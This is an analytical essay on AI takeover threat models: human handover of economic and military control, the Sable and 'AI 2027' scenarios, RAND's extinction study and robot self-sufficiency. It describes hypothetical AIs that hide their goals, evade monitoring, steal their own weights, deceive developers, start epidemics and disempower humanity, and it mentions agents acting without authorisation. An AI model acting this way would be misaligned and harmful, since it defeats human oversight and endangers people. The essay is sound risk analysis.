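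Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks events have already settled much of the old dispute over whether people would hand physical control to AI. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he recalls that around 2005 critics said nobody would be stupid enough to let an AI use the internet or work with a factory. Proponents replied by describing ingenious hacks that might get an AI past such precautions. Alexander says the only reasonable response now is "lol", because companies routinely connect AI to the internet and investors will compete to build automated factories for it. He is clearly right about the internet. The factories are still mostly a prediction, and people could let an AI run a factory while still deciding for themselves what the factory is for.

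### Why people might give AI control

*Takeover Not Required*, a March 2025 essay published by MIRI, gives a fuller version of the argument. The views are the author's own, not MIRI's. The author first points out that AI saves money. In 2016, for example, Google used an AI from DeepMind to cut the energy it spent on cooling its servers by 40%. Savings like that soon become standard, and anyone who does without them looks wasteful. People also tend to pick the best AI they can afford and switch when a better one appears. So if an AI ever becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity, the author expects it to be running much of the economy already.

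That last step is less secure than the others. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) considers a company that keeps its strongest AI to itself. Such an AI would control the company's computers but not the nation's power grid. Owners of machinery also won't necessarily put an AI in charge of it just because the AI is skilled at many tasks. One mistake can kill someone, so an owner may reasonably prefer a less capable program that behaves predictably.

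The MIRI author argues that careless users of AI will beat cautious ones in all sorts of fields. This is a reply to critics who might expect people to watch an AI closely once they have put it in charge. The author gives the example of two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. At one firm, a team studies every recommendation until it understands the reasons, while the other firm simply follows the advice. If the AI really does trade better than people, the careless firm makes much more money, because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

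Carelessness is expensive too, though. In August 2012, faulty trading software lost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. Competition rewards firms for checking an AI when the checks cost less than the losses they prevent. But this incentive gives little protection against the kind of AI that proponents worry about. An AI that trades well while it waits for a chance to pursue its own aims looks just like a good product, so a firm that searched for such aims would pay for the search and earn nothing extra from it.

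People might also be unable to check an AI's plans even if they took the time. The MIRI author compares them to a dog with an upset stomach, which couldn't guess that its cure might involve microscopes, scalpels and antibiotics from several continents. But people can often test a result without understanding how anyone arrived at it. A clinical trial can establish that a drug works even when nobody knows why. The trial measures only the drug's effects on patients, though, so it wouldn't reveal whether the plan for making the drug also gave the AI control of a dozen factories.

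The author also does not think people would take control back, although they physically could. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the whole country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics complained about the cost and the danger, and President Hoover instead led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. Switching off AI for days would cost far more, and rival countries and parties would have to agree on a threat that some experts would call exaggerated. Switching it off would also get harder every year. If AI helps a hospital save 200 patients a week instead of 100, removing it looks like killing 100 patients a week, even though the hospital would only be returning to a level everyone used to accept.

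These examples concern switching off everything at once. When people distrust one system, they can usually remove it from one job, which is much less disruptive and needs no international agreement. They can also act drastically when the danger is obvious. On 11 September 2001, US authorities cleared the country's skies of civilian aircraft within a few hours. The MIRI author could reply that this was possible because everyone had seen the attacks, since the essay accepts that people can coordinate when they all believe in the threat. That seems right, and it means handing over control is most dangerous if a misaligned AI gives no clear sign of its aims until people can no longer do without it.

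In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, another review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, The Argument's reviewer doubts that people would follow even an excellent plan for containing an AI. The reviewer points out that the United States can't stop its most valuable chips from reaching China, and that people all over the world run code from chatbots without checking it. Companies also want "AI employees" that can act independently in every role a person can fill.

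An employee's authority is conditional, however. A factory manager can order steel and hire workers only until the owners dismiss him. In Bales's terms, handover at first gives an AI more power to do things, and gives it power over people only if they can't take the job back. The handover argument convincingly explains how an AI might reach an important position, but proponents still need dependence, deception or force to explain how it would stay there once people wanted it out.

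### Sable and *AI 2027*

Two well-known takeover stories depend to different degrees on people handing control to AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a fictional company called DeepAI creates an AI called Sable. As Astral Codex Ten summarises it, the company runs Sable on all its chips at once to solve hard mathematical problems, and Sable starts to think in a way that the company's monitoring doesn't recognise. Sable ensures that its new aims carry over into the version the company sells to the public. Some of the public copies contact each other, steal a copy of the full system and some money, and rent computers to run it where nobody is watching. Sable then recruits devoted users, acquires factories and laboratories, and sabotages rival AI projects.

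Sable still needs people to keep its data centres running, so it doesn't try to kill everyone at this stage. It secretly starts an epidemic that makes huge numbers of people seriously ill. People give it enormous computing power to look for treatments, and they put barely supervised AI into jobs across the economy to make up for the lost work. The treatments help, but the disease keeps changing, so people can't safely stop relying on AI.

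In *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, people hand over control without such a catastrophe happening first. A fictional American company uses each generation of its AI to speed up development of the next. One generation develops goals that its makers didn't intend, and hides them. Researchers find signs of deception, but a Chinese competitor is close behind, and a committee votes to carry on. The AI then designs a successor to serve its own aims. The company releases this successor, officials and businesses come to rely on it, and the government lets it direct a fast-growing robot industry in order to stay ahead of China. In an alternative ending, the committee votes to slow down and people keep control.

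| Stage | Sable | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding its aims from the developer | Extraordinary ability | Considerable ability, then a human choice to carry on despite warning signs |
| Shaping the AI that people will use | Extraordinary ability, in secret | Extraordinary ability, in a job the company gave it |
| Getting computers and money | Extraordinary ability at theft and concealment | Human choice |
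| Becoming indispensable | Extraordinary ability to cause a crisis and then manage it | Great ability at useful work, and human choice to rely on it |
| Taking charge of the economy | Human choice, under pressure from the epidemic | Human choice, under pressure from competition |

In both stories, people hand physical control to an AI. Sable has to create the demand for its help, whereas in *AI 2027* the demand already exists. *AI 2027* therefore depends less on the "power of intelligence" premise, but its AI still has to be far better than people at research and regain the trust of a company that has found evidence against it. The story also requires many more people to go along with the AI for much longer, and any of them could decide differently.

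Alexander thinks Sable's twists are unnecessary. He writes that each one gives readers another chance to decide that the story "sounds kind of crazy". He particularly dislikes the opening, in which a new way of using many chips at once suddenly makes one AI dangerous. He says that if Yudkowsky and Soares think this is likely, they should have defended it, since it is what separates them from more moderate writers. He suspects that they are still answering critics from 2005, and so feel that an AI has to "earn" the scene in which people give it the economy.

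Alexander is hardly neutral, as he helped to write the story he prefers, but a plot with fewer strange events is more likely, other things being equal. He doesn't mention that the twists cover a case that a simple handover doesn't. If people were cautious and refused to put AI in charge of very much, the plot of *AI 2027* would stall, whereas Sable's epidemic could change their minds.

Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds the same gap as Alexander. She complains that the book's introduction spends only two sentences on the idea that AI will leap from below human ability to far above it, although the Sable story relies heavily on that leap. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments don't depend on it. Without the leap, Collier thinks, people would get more than one chance to learn from their mistakes. She contrasts the book's scenario with *AI 2027*, in which several AIs become more capable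 and more power-seeking over a period of years and people have many chances to catch them.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that each stage of *AI 2027* is less likely than the one before to happen by the stated date, and that the causes become less and less plausible. He also found no serious analysis of alternatives. Some of his doubts have dated. He didn't think any of his readers would yet trust an AI agent to act for them without monitoring, but by late 2026 companies were selling agents that spend their users' money. His general point that later stages are less likely still holds, as it does for any detailed story, including Sable's.

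In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Jakub Kraus (2025) objects to the Sable story, arguing that "intelligence is not the same as power". Sable gets past one obstacle after another, but Kraus points out that every obstacle is also a chance to stop it. Researchers could treat unreadable AI reasoning as a warning sign. Companies could guard their models better against theft, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI models could read everything a more capable model writes.

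He adds that the people in the story are oddly inattentive. DeepAI does no real safety testing, and there is no meaningful regulation. Intelligence agencies that detect Sable's cyberattacks always blame human hackers, and nobody ever suspects an AI of causing the epidemic, even though it lasts for years.

This criticism can be partly checked, because Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis by the time its training ends, and researchers used a real AI to prove it in November 2026. By then, companies were already testing their models for help with biological weapons, and outside investigators had published a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack. People were clearly paying more attention than they do in the story, but not enough to rely on, since companies had taken days or months to notice what some of their agents were doing.

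Kraus's point about obstacles works better against Sable than against a simple handover. Theft and epidemics tend to alarm people, but in *AI 2027* people want nearly every step to happen. They have many chances to stop, and each time stopping means giving up money or falling behind China.

### Could armies come to depend on AI?

Military force would be the most dangerous thing to hand over. Cotra argues that just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, people will need AI to defend them against AI as it gets better at hacking and flying armed drones. She expects every country's military eventually to become "wholly dependent on AI" because its rivals have AI-run militaries too. Companies will probably train all these systems in similar ways, so American and Chinese military AIs may both be misaligned. Even if their goals differ, they might cooperate to disempower both governments,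 as happens in *AI 2027*.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) argues that this dependence could let rogue agents seize "hard power", meaning military force, after they take over their own company. By the time they control the company, governments and armies may depend completely on its systems.

Jake Steckler, a former US Army officer who commanded a company with attack helicopters and drones, argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026) that an AI takeover would be much harder than it sounds. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt, Carl Shulman and others have described similar scenarios, and that a LessWrong post, *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, summarises the field. He says an AI would need to combine some of three approaches: take over existing weapons, make its own, or get human forces to stand down through threats, persuasion or control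 of something like the nuclear arsenal.

Most existing weapons are out of an AI's reach. The US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, with thousands of aircraft and tanks and millions of small arms. People operate and guard this equipment and generally keep it off the internet. Steckler, who was responsible for about $400 million worth of it, says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of that, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. The drones that the military describes as AI-enabled mostly have human pilots and use narrow programs instead of general-purpose models, and crews still have to switch them on or launch them from catapults.

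The armed forces would have to replace much of this equipment before an AI could take control of them, and Steckler thinks they would do so slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns had made horse cavalry obsolete. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks, a technology from the 1970s, in its nuclear command system until 2019. A slower change would give people more time to learn about the risks of AI.

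This is a strong argument against a sudden military handover, but old equipment protects a country only if it can still win battles. The horses of the 1940s didn't stop tanks from deciding the war, and a few thousand AI-controlled weapons might matter more than a much larger number of human-operated ones. Armies also change faster when they are fighting. Ukraine was making more than a million drones a year by 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion, though people piloted most of them. And helicopters that an AI can't disable still need fuel and spare parts, and a failure of civilian networks would delay their delivery.

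Steckler also thinks that, although an AI might overcome any single obstacle, it is unlikely to overcome all of them. How unlikely depends, as with the many routes to takeover, on whether the steps have a common cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a handover of the army takes five decisions, each with a 50% chance of favouring the AI. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all five favour it is about 3%. Now suppose that the world is equally likely to be one of intense military rivalry or one of caution. Each decision has a 90% chance of favouring the AI in the first and a 10% chance in the second. The overall chance for each decision is still 50%, but the chance that all five favour the AI rises to about 30%.

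Cotra essentially argues that rivalry is a common cause of decisions to give AI physical control. A government that has given AI control of its air defences because of China will probably feel the same pressure about its drones. The bottlenecks Steckler describes are partly a common cause of delay, since the same bureaucracy slows every program. So they disagree largely about whether fear of a rival can overcome institutional habits before people have learned how to control AI.

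Governments also have reasons to keep any AI company from becoming too powerful. Stefan Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Only about 8 percentage points come from routes led by the head of an AI company alone, mainly because the company's government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Torges considers ambitious humans with obedient AI. A misaligned AI that took over a company would face the same government, but the takeover might be harder to notice because the company would appear to be operating as usual.

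Steckler thinks the threats that badly controlled military AI already poses deserve more attention, whatever one thinks of takeover. He argues that many of the remedies for these threats would also reduce the risk of takeover, and that national security officials, who tend to dismiss takeover stories, would be more willing to adopt them.

### AI in the armed forces in 2026

The American military embraced AI in 2026, though mostly for advice. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) reports that the Secretary of Defense signed a memorandum on 9 January ordering the creation of an "AI-first" fighting force. In Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven, a system from the software company Palantir. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says this put AI at the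 heart of American warfighting. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes reports that the Pentagon used AI to suggest hundreds of targets, locate them, rank them and assess whether attacking them was legal.

People still made the final decisions, but the speed of the work can weaken that safeguard. An officer who has to review 300 suggested targets in ten hours has two minutes for each. Critics warned about this problem at a hearing in Washington in September, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Global Challenges Foundation, 2025) adds that rivals push each other to respond faster, so commanders may rely on an AI's recommendation instead of waiting for a detailed analysis. The foundation considers AI in nuclear command systems the most serious long-term risk.

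Advice of this kind partly avoids Steckler's objection. An AI doesn't have to control a helicopter if it can influence where the crew fires. A misaligned adviser could do terrible damage that way, for instance by giving a false warning during a nuclear crisis. It would find it much harder to rule a country, because it would have to get soldiers to act against their own government, and many of them would notice what they were doing.

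The Pentagon may want to go further. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said autonomous weapons would be a "key and essential part of everything we do", according to Security Boulevard's *Pentagon Grapples With Securing AI as It Moves Toward Autonomous Warfare* (2026). He also worried about whether the military could trust the networks and models behind them.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic counts against the idea that a government would never give up an AI it had come to rely on. According to the Brennan Center, Anthropic wanted restrictions on the use of its AI. The Pentagon refused, declared the company a "supply chain risk" and barred it from defence contracts, which Anthropic has challenged. The Cipher Brief quotes a speaker who told officials that all the armed services were using Anthropic's systems and were supposed to stop within two months. The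 order doesn't prove that they could stop without difficulty.

But the Pentagon was getting rid of one supplier and had others to choose from. Sam Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes close ties with OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic. An analysis from Fudan University, citing Reuters, describes a classified agreement that lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for any lawful government purpose. Under the agreement, the AI should not go into autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision, but Google has no veto over the government's decisions. The January memorandum also required systems whose components the military can replace quickly. Having several suppliers and replaceable components makes the military less likely to depend on any one AI, even as its dependence on AI in general continues to grow. If Cotra is right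 that companies train their systems in similar ways, switching systems might not remove a shared fault.

Some politicians want stricter limits. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports on a bill in Congress that would prohibit the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill doesn't specify what those levels are, so an officer who has two minutes to review each target might satisfy it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* notes that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a ban on "killer robots". A ban on the weapons alone would still allow militaries to use AI to choose targets for human crews.

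### Spending money, driving cars and making decisions

Ordinary users were also giving AI more authority by late 2026. On 2 December, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) says Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with Meta's competing agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026).

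This is much as Alexander would have predicted. Nobody had to trick these users, who wanted help with shopping and email. Each handed over very little and can disconnect the agent at any time. Still, if ten million agents could each spend $100, together they could spend a billion dollars. But they would spend it through banks that can block payments, on goods that people make and deliver, and millions of customers would soon see the charges.

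Driverless cars are a better test of physical control, since an AI steers a heavy machine among people. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused freeway rides across the country. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that the cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. They have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million miles.

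The MIRI author's hospital example suggests that people won't take back control from an AI that saves lives. California did take some control back from driverless cars, although the safety figures favoured the cars. It acted within a single industry and without any international agreement. But this was an easy case, because the misbehaviour was visible, human drivers could take over the journeys at once, and the company cooperated. It will be harder to act in an industry where the AI's mistakes are hard to see and nobody remembers how to do the work without it. Even in California, the authorities left the cars on city streets, so the overall handover of control to AI slowed only a little.

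That same month, how much control people should hand over to AI became a public dispute. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and that in many cases it should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, both supported keeping humans in charge. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that he distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car.

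The distinction is sensible, but handing tasks to AI could blur it. Driving a car and deciding which lorries deliver food to a city during a shortage are both tasks, but whoever does the second has a good deal of power over the city. If people give AI thousands of such tasks one at a time, they may never face a decision that looks like giving it the government. All the leaders in the dispute could keep their word about human control and still sell systems that make that control harder to exercise.

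On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, proposes a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, independent checks, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Britain will promote the compact when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Disclosure and independent checks matter most for handover, because people are more likely to take control back if they find out early that something is wrong. But *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI. In early December 2026 the compact was still a proposal, and companies were free to connect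 their agents to as many accounts and machines as customers would allow.

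## Could an AI kill everyone and keep its machines running?

An AI that people had put in charge of armies, factories and food supplies could disempower humanity without killing anyone. Causing human extinction would be much harder, because the AI would have to kill over eight billion people, including those on remote islands and in submarines, and then replace all the human work that keeps its computers running. Takeover stories tend to cover both tasks in a few paragraphs, but some researchers have tried to work out what those tasks would involve.

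### The RAND study

In 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* for RAND, an American research organisation. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and counted an attempt as successful only if every human died.

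Vermeer summarised the results in *Scientific American*'s *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change, and found that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, the explosions could not reach everybody. Fires in the places with the most to burn would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. Still, a *Nature Food* study cited in Archer's *So AI Is Going to Kill Us All. How, Exactly?* (2026) estimated that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, which would leave about three billion alive.

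Disease came closer, but a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Reducing 8.2 billion people to 5,000 would mean killing about 99.99994% of them. The team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. But some communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to reach them some other way.

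Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, since people could move as far as the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them would make all of Earth uninhabitable for people. Vermeer notes that this is less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year. Industry could therefore produce that much, but the project would be very hard to hide. It would be much more feasible for an AI that already runs the chemical plants than for one that has to avoid international monitoring.

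So three researchers who expected a negative answer found one method that would probably fail and two that might work. Vermeer writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone, though each method would be immensely difficult and none could happen by accident. He lists four things the AI would need:

1. an objective of causing extinction
2. control of the key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical factories
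3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
4. the ability to carry on without people, because it would have to hunt down survivors after society had begun to collapse

The team concluded that an AI without all four would fail, but that someone could plausibly build an AI that had them, perhaps unintentionally.

The first requirement seems too strict. An AI that wanted only land and energy could make the planet unlivable as a side effect of using them. But to kill everyone, the damage would have to reach every refuge, which would take industry on a planetary scale.

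Vermeer also argues against shutting down AI development, because people value its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent gases, watch for pandemics and fund AI safety research. The study supports those measures fairly directly, but it gives less support to his advice against a shutdown, which depends on how likely extinction is. The team did not estimate that likelihood and doubted that numerical forecasts would help policymakers much.

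### Would the AI need to hurry?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats of this kind, objected that RAND had the order of events wrong, because an AI could take control first and cause extinction afterwards. Conquerors seldom win by killing everyone in the territory they want. In May 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or roughly one in every 8,000 Dutch people. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then bring about extinction by any method and over any length of time, and could even order some of its subjects to make the weapons.

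Like the Normans at Hastings, the Germans already had an army when they arrived. Their victory is good evidence that control requires far fewer deaths than extinction does, but an AI would still have to acquire the kind of force that made people surrender.

The argument is a strong reply to RAND, though. An AI that already ruled would control the physical systems and have much less to hide. Isolated communities would be a smaller problem because it could spend decades finding them. It could also wait to kill people until it had enough robots to replace human workers.

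Waiting also has drawbacks for the AI. As long as people run the power stations, they can strike, sabotage the equipment or secretly build a rival system, so the AI has to keep control the whole time. If it waits until people are no threat to it, it loses one of its main reasons for killing them, though it might still want the land they live on.

The reply's case for extinction also depends on an AI first gaining control. It gives no reason to believe an AI could do so, but anyone who already expects a takeover has to take RAND's obstacles less seriously.

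### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

RAND was studying extinction, while its critics were mostly worried about loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) try to separate such claims in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They distinguish three permanent outcomes: extinction, disempowerment and irreversible collapse. In an irreversible collapse, people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation.

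Extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment each need a different argument. To show that extinction would follow, one must explain why scattered survivors with different ways of life would all fail to adapt. For irreversible collapse, one must explain why the survivors would never rebuild, and even centuries of failure would not prove that they never could. Permanent disempowerment can happen without a disaster, so it should be judged by whether people could still change the AI's aims or take back its authority, rather than by the number of deaths.

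Sienicki and Sienicki also divide the route to catastrophe into five links: a dangerous AI process has effects in the real world, they spread, attempts to stop them fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and recovery fails. Evidence for one link does not establish the next. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, is good evidence that AI agents can do unauthorised things with real consequences, but little evidence that people would fail to stop something much larger, and none that survivors of a catastrophe would fail to recover. AI's original mathematical proofs show great ability, which may make the early links more likely, but they have no bearing on whether a fishing village could survive a pandemic.

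Their formula for the total risk has two parts:

P(permanent outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent outcome without a catastrophe)

Here Q is the chance that humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes if a catastrophe occurs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, Q is 95%, and the chance of permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe is 3%. The chance of a catastrophe that leads to a permanent outcome is then 0.5% (10% × 5%), and the total chance of a permanent outcome is 3.5%. Treating every catastrophe as permanent would raise the first figure to 10%, which is twenty times too high. Six sevenths of the total risk comes from disempowerment without a catastrophe, which a study of catastrophes alone would miss.

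Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates, and the formula doesn't determine which numbers to use. It does help show where people disagree. For instance, RAND's findings about survivors raise Q but don't reduce the second part. The objection about Rotterdam mainly concerns the second part.

### What would fail first?

RAND's fourth requirement is *self-sufficiency*, the ability of AI systems to maintain their own chips, power and factories without human labour. Archer explains that an AI that attacks early would struggle to meet this requirement because transformers fail, pumps break, generators need fuel and data centres need cooling. An AI that launched every nuclear weapon would also destroy much of the equipment it ran on.

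Electricity would probably fail first. Coal and gas power stations need a constant supply of fuel, and a fault in one part of a grid can quickly bring down the rest. On 28 April 2025, a blackout spread across mainland Spain and Portugal within seconds. Engineers had restored nearly all the power by the next morning, but they had working telephones, staffed power stations and help from neighbouring countries. Data centres usually keep only enough diesel to run for a day or a few days. If everyone had died in late 2026, nearly all of the world's AI would probably have stopped running within days or weeks.

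An AI that prepared for this could last much longer. A base with 10,000 H100 chips, which on the earlier assumptions could run 100,000 copies at human speed, would need 13 megawatts. If solar panels produced a fifth of their maximum output on average, the base would need about 65 megawatts of panels, covering between one and two square kilometres, plus batteries for the night. Companies already build much larger solar farms.

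Replacing chips might not be the AI's most urgent problem, though critics often cite chip factories as the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work about 200 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 8% of the chips would have such a fault each year. Many of these faults are temporary, but even if each one destroyed a chip, an AI that started with a million chips would still have about 430,000 after ten years. The real figure could be lower because old chips fail more often, but the AI would still have years to find a replacement.

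The AI would need robots throughout those years to replace faulty parts, clean the solar panels and mend the cooling system. The robots would wear out too, and their batteries would last perhaps five to ten years in heavy use. The AI could stockpile spare parts, but that would only delay its shutdown unless it could eventually make new robots.

Making new chips would be harder still. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has more than 80,000 employees. It relies on machines from ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that makes the equipment for printing the finest patterns on chips. Each of ASML's most advanced machines has over 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers, which in turn need mines, refineries, chemical works and machine shops. Even with experienced staff and generous government support, TSMC needed more than three years to build its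 first factory in Arizona and start large-scale production.

An AI wouldn't have to reproduce all of this. Much of human industry produces food, housing, clothes and medicine, which an AI doesn't need. An AI could also use older kinds of chip, which are simpler to make but use much more electricity for the same work. In *How fast is post AGI growth*, an interview by the Oxford research institute Forethought, the physicist Damon Binder argues that cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit a fast-growing economy. An electrical transformer that lasts five years is good enough when everything is due to be replaced in two.

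Nobody knows how small a self-sufficient industry could be. If it had to be about as large as the whole economy that now supports chipmaking, the AI would have to wait until robots had replaced tens of millions of workers. If a few factories and mines were enough, the AI might be ready much sooner. In either case, its machines would have to be able to make every part they need before its stockpile runs out. The lack of a single part, such as a bearing or a purified chemical, could eventually stop everything else.

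An AI that could not keep its machines running without people would do better to keep some alive as workers. They might have terrible lives, but humanity would not be extinct.

### How fast could robots multiply?

The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.66 million industrial robots at work at the end of 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. The table below shows how long it would take to get from that number to a billion. A billion robots running day and night could work about as many hours as the world's labour force.

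| Time for the number to double | Robots after two years | Time to reach one billion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years, the rate of 2024 | 5.5 million | 62 years |
| 1 year | 19 million | 7.7 years |
| 6 months | 75 million | 3.9 years |
| 3 months | 1.2 billion | 1.9 years |
| 1 week | More than the Earth has material for | 8 weeks |

The starting number overstates how many robots would be useful, since most are mechanical arms that are fixed to a factory floor and repeat one task. If only one in a hundred could help build a new economy, reaching a billion useful robots would take about 6.6 more doublings. This adds about 6.6 years if the number doubles annually, but only about 20 months if it doubles every three months.

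Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. He uses standard American data on how much each industry buys from every other to calculate how fast the whole system could grow if labour were free. If machines worth $100 can make another $100 worth of machines in a year, after replacing their own worn-out parts, and all the new machines are put to work, the total doubles every year. Human economies grow much more slowly, partly because they are short of workers and partly because people consume most of what they produce.

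According to Forethought's summary of the interview, the estimate holds even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. But it assumes an economy where machines already do all the work. It is good evidence about how quickly capable robots could multiply, but not about when anyone will have robots that can repair a mine or wire a factory.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe how an economy might reach that point. They expect AI to direct human workers first, then robot factories to run by themselves, and finally nanotechnology to take over production. In the first stage, they guess that better guidance could make each worker twice as productive, better management could triple output, and the number of manual workers could double. Together these would multiply output by twelve, which they round to about ten.

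A tenfold increase would matter a great deal for robots. Companies installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024. Ten times as many would be 5.4 million a year, enough to double the existing stock in less than a year, though people would still do most of the physical work. A single industry has grown like this before. The United States made fewer than 6,000 aircraft in 1939 and more than 96,000 in 1944, about four doublings in five years. But it did so by diverting workers and materials from other uses, which an entire economy can't do.

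Davidson and Hadshar still expect factories to grow more slowly than AI improves. The computation AI chips provide per dollar doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI programs doubles at least once a year. *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that the efficiency of robots would double perhaps every one to four years. It also takes robots longer to build more robots than it takes AI to improve AI.

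Some forecasts go much further. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and the limits that natural resources would impose. Weekly doubling could last only briefly, because if each robot weighed 100 kilograms, the robots would outweigh the Earth after about a year. Doubling that fast would also require machines very different from any in today's factories.

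A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* proposed living machines, since fruit flies can double their total weight every one to three days without worldwide supply chains. The commenter suggested that swarms of such creatures could merge into larger biological robots, which would then build ordinary factories. The flies are evidence that fast copying is possible, but they live on food that something else has to grow, and nobody knows how to make them merge into a robot. The biological route to nanotechnology has much the same problems.

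Cotra has predicted that an AI civilisation would develop nanotechnology, or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light, within a year or two of inventing its own successors. *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, separates this prediction from her claim that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated AI research, which it calls "quite plausible". Someone who accepts that claim could still reasonably expect the factories needed to build spacecraft to take ten or twenty years, because improving AI software requires only computers.

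### Two years to build a robot economy

*AI 2027* has a very short timetable. In the version where AI takes over, the company releases its strongest AI to the public in 2028. The AI then directs the construction of a robot economy with government approval, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

If the number of robots doubles every year, there would be about 19 million after two years. Running day and night, they could work as many hours as about 80 million people, well over twice the number who now work in America's factories, mines, power stations, building sites and transport. That might be enough for a self-sufficient industry, provided the robots could do everything those workers do. If the useful starting stock is a hundred times smaller, the AI would have only 190,000 robots after two years, which almost certainly isn't enough. For there to be enough by then, the robots would have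 to double every few months, much faster than Binder estimates, or human workers would have to build a great many more at the start.

The dates matter less than the interval between the AI's arrival and its self-sufficiency, which the physical bottlenecks affect. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. If the AI arrived in 2032 instead, more and better robots might already be available to it.

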